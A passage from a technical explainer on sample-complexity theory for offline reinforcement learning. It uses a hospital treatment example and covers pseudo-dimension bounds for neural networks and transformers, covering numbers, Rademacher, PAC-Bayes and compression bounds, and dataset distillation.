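for a parameter $\lambda$ of the algorithm. The best $\lambda$ gives $2H\sqrt{E}/\Delta$. With Bellman completeness, $E$ is of order $H^3C\log(|\mathcal{Q}||\mathcal{G}|)/n$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the class that contains the images of $\mathcal{Q}$ under the Bellman operator. So the size of the classes affects only $E$, and a small $\Delta$ can make the bound useless for a class of any size.

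The gap condition doesn't suit continuous doses, because some other dose is always almost as good as the best. For linear value functions, the paper replaces it with a curvature condition, under which moving away from the best action lowers the value by at least a power of the distance moved. A penalty for departing from a reference policy also works. Each of these three conditions can be combined with any of three ways to control the estimation error: completeness, a class that contains the density ratio of the best policy, or a low-rank structure in the Bellman errors. The low-rank approach needs data in which each sampled policy generates two independent transitions, which ordinary hospital records don't provide. One combination gives the first guarantee with function approximation for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used offline algorithm.

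*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect of such a penalty almost exactly for one-step decisions. The penalty, subtracted from the expected reward, is $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned policy and the doctors' policy. The best policy then multiplies each of the doctors' probabilities by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the action's expected reward, and rescales. With rewards between 0 and 1, no probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^\eta$, so the penalty limits the concentrability coefficient.

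For a table of $S$ patient types and $A$ actions, the smallest achievable loss is of order $\sqrt{SAC/n}$ when the penalty is weak and $\eta SAC/n$ when it is strong, up to logarithms. The pseudo-dimension of the table is $SA$, so the weak-penalty rate is the transfer rate at $\rho=1$. With 1,000 types, two actions, $\eta=1$ and a million records, the strong-penalty rate is at most about 0.005, compared with 0.07 for the weak-penalty rate. But Ji and colleagues measure the loss against the best penalised policy, which stays close to what the doctors already did and may be far from the best treatment.

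### What a few new trials would add

If the hospital could also treat $m$ new patients and choose their treatments, the lower bound of Nguyen-Tang and Arora for one-step decisions would become

$$\min\Big\{\Big(\frac{Cd}{n}\Big)^{1/(2\rho)},\ \sqrt{\frac dm}\Big\}$$

up to constants. In the running example, a million old records are worth about 100,000 new patients at $\rho=1$ and only about 1,000 at $\rho=2$. In the worst case, combining the two sources does no better than using the more informative one alone, again up to constants.

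The hospital might keep only a value function fitted to the records, and not the records themselves. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, prove that even if this function is within $\zeta H$ of $Q^*$ at every state and action, reaching an average loss of $\epsilon$ can take on the order of $H^3d^2/\epsilon^2$ new episodes, as many as learning from scratch. The theorem requires $\epsilon$ to be smaller than a constant times $\zeta H$, so it doesn't apply to a function that is already more accurate than the target. Li and Zhang do prove a saving when, at each state and action, the fitted function is either exactly right or wrong by at least a fixed amount, because a modest number of new trials can then show where it is right.

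## How large is the pseudo-dimension for neural networks, and what else can measure complexity?

Most offline reinforcement learning software represents Q-functions with neural networks, which have far more parameters than the hospital's linear class. A network passes the state and action through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds the products and a constant. In every layer but the last, a ReLU then replaces negative results with zero.

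Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the pseudo-dimension of networks with $W$ weights (including the constants) in $L$ layers is at most of order $WL\log W$. They also proved that some networks of that size reach order $WL\log(W/L)$.

### Counting on and off patterns

A unit with weight $w$ and constant $b$ is on for a patient with lactate $x$ when $wx+b>0$. For two patients with lactate 1 and 3, the lines $w+b=0$ and $3w+b=0$ cut the plane of pairs $(w,b)$ into four regions, and within each region the unit is on for a fixed set of patients. With $m$ different lactate levels there are $2m$ regions, far fewer than $2^m$ when $m$ is large.

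The proof repeats this count layer by layer, using a refinement of a 1968 theorem by Hugh Warren. Any $m$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $k\le m$ variables have at most $2(2emD/k)^k$ sign patterns.

In the first layer, the input to each unit is linear in the weights, so the theorem limits the number of regions. Inside a region, each unit's output for each record is either zero or a fixed linear function of the weights. The second layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, which gives polynomials of degree 2. Their signs cut every region into smaller ones, and so on up to the output, which has degree $L$. Let $k_i$ be the number of units in layer $i$ and $W_i$ the number of weights in layers 1 to $i$. The number of patterns of above and below on $m$ records is then at most

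$$\prod_{i=1}^{L}2\Big(\frac{2em\,i\,k_i}{W_i}\Big)^{W_i}.$$

Pseudo-shattering requires $2^m$ patterns, so

$$m\le L+S\log_2\!\big(4eR\log_2(2eR)\big),\qquad S=\sum_iW_i,\quad R=\sum_i i\,k_i.$$

A weight in the last layer appears in only one factor, but a weight in the first layer appears in all $L$, so $S$ can be as large as $WL$.

The lower bound comes from a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. Suppose $n$ weights have $m$ digits each. The input specifies a weight and a digit, the first layer selects the weight, and later layers strip off digits until they reach the specified one. The weights can store any table of $mn$ zeros and ones, so the network shatters $mn$ points. Stripping off several digits at a time gives the extra logarithm.

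Bartlett and colleagues bound the VC dimension of the sign of the output, and say that this equals the pseudo-dimension for any fixed architecture. The equality fails for the small network $f(x)=a\,\sigma(wx+b)+c$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. This function is monotone, so its sign changes at most once and the VC dimension is 2. But the class pseudo-shatters the three points 0, 1 and 2 with thresholds 0, 10 and 20. The function $1+12\sigma(x-\frac13)$ is above, below and above the thresholds, $19-12\sigma(\frac53-x)$ is below, above and below, and straight lines give the other six patterns. The upper bound still holds for the pseudo-dimension because subtracting a threshold doesn't raise the degree of the output, and the lower bound holds because the pseudo-dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension.

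### Attention

A hospital might want a value function that takes a patient's whole history as input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process such a history with attention, which replaces each day's representation with an average over the other days, using weights that depend on the data.

The same counting argument works for "hard" attention, where each day copies from whichever day has the highest score, because the signs of the differences between scores determine what each day copies. For histories of length $T$, *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves an upper bound of order $LW\log(TW)$ and a nearly matching lower bound. With a million weights, going from ten days to a thousand raises the upper bound by less than a third.

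Real transformers use softmax attention, which involves exponentials, so the count of polynomial signs doesn't apply. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the VC dimension of a fixed softmax architecture by order $n^4$ for inputs of length $n$. Attention computes an exponential for each pair of positions, about $n^2$ in total, and the theorem used in the proof gives a bound that grows with the square of that number. Lengthening the input from ten days to a thousand multiplies the bound by 100 million. The paper's lower bound is only linear in $n$, so the true growth could be much slower.

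*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that the pseudo-dimension of a fixed transformer architecture is finite, and uses it instead of a sup-norm cover. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) bounds the pseudo-dimension by counting the arithmetic operations needed to compute the output, then converts it into a covering number.

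### A critic with 72,193 weights

A critic is a network that estimates a Q-function. A typical critic for a simulated running robot with 17 body measurements and 6 motors has 23 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units. Its three layers have $24\times256+257\times256+257=72{,}193$ weights in total, so $WL\ln W$ is about 2.4 million. The explicit formula, with $S=150{,}273$ and $R=771$, gives about 2.5 million.

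A standard benchmark dataset for such a robot has $n$ = one million transitions, so $d/n$ is 2.5. For large $d$, the chaining bound on the worst deviation is about $12V\sqrt{d/n}$, which here is 19 times the full range $V$ of the values. The bound falls below $V$ only at about 365 million transitions. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* uses neural networks with pseudo-dimension of order $WL\log W$ as an example of its theory, but with this $d/n$ its rate also exceeds the range of the rewards, even with perfect data coverage.

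Counting the functions that a computer can represent gives tighter bounds. With 32 bits per weight, there are at most $2^{2{,}310{,}176}$ critics, so their pseudo-dimension is at most 2.31 million, below the theorem's 2.5 million. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then limit the worst deviation to $0.89V$. This is 21 times smaller than the chaining bound but still useless in practice.

A trained critic can be accurate even when the bound is vacuous, because the bound covers every setting of the weights and every data distribution, while training reaches one setting on one distribution. It is also only an upper bound. Bartlett and colleagues prove their lower bound with a network of at least eight layers, so it doesn't show that a three-layer critic can shatter close to a million points.

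If a class shattered $2n$ points, there would be a problem that no learner could solve from $n$ records. In this problem, the $2n$ points are equally likely and coin tosses decide their labels. At least half of the points are missing from the records, and the learner can only guess their labels, so on average it is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The robot's data may look nothing like this, and knowing the architecture isn't enough to tell whether it does.

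Held-out records can settle part of it. With 100,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality determines the average loss of one fixed function to within 0.43% of its range, at 95% confidence, for a network of any size. (What this implies for a new policy still depends on coverage.)

### Increasing functions

A finite pseudo-dimension guarantees finite covers but isn't necessary for them. Suppose the hospital assumes only that a patient's risk never falls as lactate rises. After rescaling, the candidates are all nondecreasing functions from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$.

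This class has infinite pseudo-dimension. Take any $m$ points in increasing order and give them the thresholds $\frac1{m+1},\frac2{m+1},\dots,\frac m{m+1}$. A function can pass slightly above or slightly below each threshold and still increase, so all $2^m$ patterns occur.

It also has small covers. Sort the records by lactate and split them into $k$ equal groups. On each group, replace $f$ by its value at the group's lowest patient, rounded down to a multiple of $1/k$. The error within a group is at most the rise of $f$ across the group plus $1/k$. The rises add up to at most 1, so the average error is at most $2/k$. There are $\binom{2k}{k}\le4^k$ possible step functions of this kind, so

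$$\log N_1(\varepsilon,\mathcal{F})\le k\log4\approx\frac{2.8}{\varepsilon}\qquad\text{for }k=\frac2\varepsilon.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$ there are about $1.4\times10^{11}$ step functions, whose logarithm is 25.7.

The pseudo-dimension is infinite because it counts differences of any size, including ones far below the tolerance of the cover. The fat-shattering dimension at margin $\alpha$ ignores these small differences. A set of points is shattered at this margin only if there are thresholds $t_i$ such that, for every subset of the points, some function is at least $t_i+\alpha$ on the subset and at most $t_i-\alpha$ on the rest.

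For nondecreasing functions with values in $[0,1]$, the fat-shattering dimension at margin $\alpha$ is at most $1/(2\alpha)$. If the class shatters points $x_1 < \dots < x_d$ with thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_d$, some function in it is at least $t_i+\alpha$ at $x_i$ and at most $t_{i+1}-\alpha$ at $x_{i+1}$. Since that function is nondecreasing, consecutive thresholds are at least $2\alpha$ apart. All the thresholds lie between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, so there are at most $1/(2\alpha)$ of them. At a margin of 0.05, the bound is ten.

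The theorem of Mendelson and Vershynin therefore bounds the logarithm of the $L_2$ covering number at tolerance $t$ by a constant times $\log^2(2/t)/t$. Noga Alon and colleagues proved in 1997 that a bounded class has uniform convergence over all distributions exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin.

### Slower rates for larger classes

Suppose $\log N_2(\varepsilon)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-p}$. The contribution of scale $\varepsilon_k$ to the chaining sum is then of order

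$$\varepsilon_k\sqrt{\frac{\log N_2(\varepsilon_k)}{n}}\approx\frac{\varepsilon_k^{\,1-p/2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

If $p<2$, the contributions shrink as the scale gets finer and the total is of order $n^{-1/2}$. If $p=2$, every scale contributes equally and the total is of order $n^{-1/2}\log n$. If $p>2$, the finest scales dominate, so it is better to stop at a tolerance $\alpha$ and accept an error of $\alpha$. The best choice is $\alpha=n^{-1/p}$, which gives a total error of the same order.

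Least squares can do better when the class contains the true function. Only functions near the truth matter, so the sum can start at the distance $r$ between the fitted function and the truth. Balancing $r^{1-p/2}/\sqrt n$ against $r^2$ gives a mean squared error of $r^2=n^{-2/(2+p)}$. (This $r^2$ is the critical radius in the analysis of fitted Q-iteration by Duan and colleagues.)

| Logarithm of the covering number | Worst deviation | Mean squared error of least squares |
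|---|---|---|
| $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d\log n/n$ |
| $\varepsilon^{-p}$ with $p<2$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-2/(2+p)}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\log n/\sqrt n$ | $\log n/\sqrt n$ |
| $\varepsilon^{-p}$ with $p>2$ | $n^{-1/p}$ | $n^{-1/p}$ |

Nondecreasing functions have $p=1$ up to logarithms, so their root-mean-square error falls like $n^{-1/3}$. Halving the error takes eight times as many records, compared with four times as many for a linear class.

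For functions of $D$ inputs that are only assumed to be Lipschitz, $p=D$. With the robot's 23 inputs, the bound on the worst deviation falls like $n^{-1/23}$, so halving the bound takes about 8.4 million times as many records. This class has no weights to count, but its covers are so large that the bound requires even more data than it does for the network.

### Measuring the size of the weights

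Other bounds depend on how large the weights are instead of how many there are. Consider the linear functions $w\cdot\phi(x)$ whose weight vector has length at most $R$, with features of length at most $X$. The largest signed average over the class is $R$ times the length of $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\phi(x_i)$. The cross terms in its squared length average to zero because the signs are independent, so

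$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|w\|\le R}\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,w\cdot\phi(x_i)\Big|\le\frac{RX}{\sqrt n}.$$

This is a bound on the Rademacher complexity. With $R=10$, $X=1$ and 10,000 records, the bound is 0.1 whether there are eight features or a million, while the pseudo-dimension of the class would be eight in the first case and a million in the second.

The Rademacher complexity also depends on the actual records, so one can estimate it by attaching random signs to the records and training the network to match them. If the network can match any signs, the complexity is at its maximum and the bound is vacuous.

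Limiting each weight separately helps much less for deep networks. Suppose every weight in the critic lies between $-1$ and 1 and every input between 0 and 1. In *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, Ou and Bölcskei (2024) use the fact that changing every weight by at most $\eta$ changes the output by at most $L(w+1)^L\eta$, where $w$ is the width of the network. For the critic this is $3\times257^3\,\eta$, or about 51 million times $\eta$. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore requires rounding the weights to multiples of $2^{-29}$, which takes about 30 bits per weight. The logarithm of this cover's size is about 1.5 million, compared with 10 million from Haussler's bound at pseudo-dimension 2.5 million and values between 0 and 1.

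Ou and Bölcskei also prove a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to constants when the width and depth are both at least 60. For the class of all networks of that size with bounded weights, a better proof could therefore improve only the constants in the bound obtained by rounding the weights.

Norm-based bounds limit the norms of whole weight matrices, which can give much smaller covers when those norms are small. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) covers each matrix in a transformer separately, multiplies each error by how much the later layers can amplify it, and adds up the results. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so if each of ten layers can double an error, an error in the first can become about 500 times larger after passing through the other nine.

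The proof in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) uses the transformer's normalisation steps, which limit the size of each layer's input however large the earlier weights are. According to Yang and colleagues, one earlier norm-based bound for transformers does not depend on input length but grows exponentially with depth.

### Bounds that come close to measured performance

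A bound can also depend on the particular function that training returns. Suppose we fix a code in advance and the trained function takes $C$ bits to write in it. If the union bound gives functions with shorter descriptions a larger share of the failure probability, the complexity term for the trained function is about $C\log 2$ instead of the logarithm of the size of the whole class.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to language models fine-tuned on tasks whose answers a program can check. For a 1,000-bit update to the model, 10,000 training prompts and many sampled answers per prompt, their formula bounds the gap at about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. They train a model with ordinary fine-tuning, then transfer what it learned into an update with very few parameters, and only that final update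 counts towards $C$. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy, and the compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

(Zhu and colleagues write that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity grow with the number of parameters. For Rademacher complexity this isn't always true, as the linear class with bounded weights shows.)

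This method can't be applied directly to the hospital. A checker can score any answer the model gives to a training prompt, but the hospital's records contain outcomes only for the treatments doctors gave.

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) compare a bound with measured returns on four simulated robot tasks in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. The bound applies to a policy drawn at random, and its complexity term is the divergence of the sampling distribution from one fixed beforehand. They say that using the total reward of whole trajectories instead of Bellman errors reduces the growth of the required data from $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ to $(1-\gamma)^{-1}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, these factors are 100 million and 100. The certified return rose with the measured return during training, and on one task it became informative within 100,000 steps.

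There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The algorithm collects new trajectories throughout training rather than learning from a fixed dataset. The proof also assumes that changing one day of a trajectory changes the weighted return by at most that day's largest discounted reward. This can fail because the weight is the ratio of the whole trajectory's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Changing one action to one the new policy never takes makes the weight zero, which removes the rewards of every day. So the stated constants are too small unless the data comes from the policy being evaluated.

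### Shrinking the dataset

The pseudo-dimension also determines how small a dataset can be and still approximate a larger one. We can treat the hospital's $n$ records as the whole population and draw $m$ of them at random. By uniform convergence, every value function's loss on the sample is within $t$ of its loss on the full dataset once $m$ is of order $p/t^2$ times the squared range of the losses, where $p$ is the pseudo-dimension of the class of losses. The required $m$ doesn't depend on $n$.

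Gupta, Saket and Raghuveer (2025), in *Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets*, construct synthetic records instead of sampling real ones. Without training a model, their algorithm draws $k$ random linear Q-functions and adjusts the synthetic records until each function has nearly the same average squared Bellman loss on the synthetic data as on the real data.

For ordinary regression with $d$ features, $k$ of order $d^2$ is necessary and, up to logarithmic factors, sufficient. The squared loss of a linear function depends on the data only through the average products of pairs of variables, counting the label as a variable and including squares. With the hospital's eight features there are $9\times10/2=45$ such averages, and fewer than 45 functions always leave some combination of these averages undetermined.

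The Bellman loss contains a maximum over actions, so a short list of averages no longer determines it. The proof instead relies on the chance that a random function points in almost exactly the same direction as one whose loss doesn't match. This chance is so small that $k$ has to grow like $e^{O(d\log d)}$. For $d=8$, $e^{d\log d}$ is about 17 million, though the actual requirement also depends on an unspecified constant in the exponent. The pseudo-dimension $p$ of the losses enters only as a multiplying factor.

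The theorem guarantees that any synthetic dataset that matches the $k$ sampled losses closely enough also matches the loss of every linear Q-function with weights of length at most 1. Its statement gives no size for the synthetic dataset, but the proof shows that on the order of $(d/\Delta^2)\log(1/\Delta)$ of the synthetic records are enough to reveal a mismatch of size $\Delta$.

Gupta and colleagues reduce $k$ to order $d^2$ when the features are a sum $\phi_1(s)+\phi_2(a)$ of a state part and an action part, which they call natural because software often concatenates the two. A linear Q-function of such features ranks the actions in the same order in every state, because the state adds the same amount to every action's value, so its greedy policy would give every patient the same treatment. The hospital's class has separate weights for each action, so it doesn't satisfy the condition.

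The guarantee also covers only the loss on the training records. That loss includes the next-state variance, and earlier it was lower for the constant 3.33 than for the true function. Perfect distillation would leave that ranking unchanged unless each state and action always leads to the same next state.

The experiments used two-layer neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, and only 20 random functions. On three simple control tasks, fitted Q-iteration did much better with the synthetic records than with a random subset of the same size. On two of the tasks, the larger synthetic datasets worked about as well as the full dataset.
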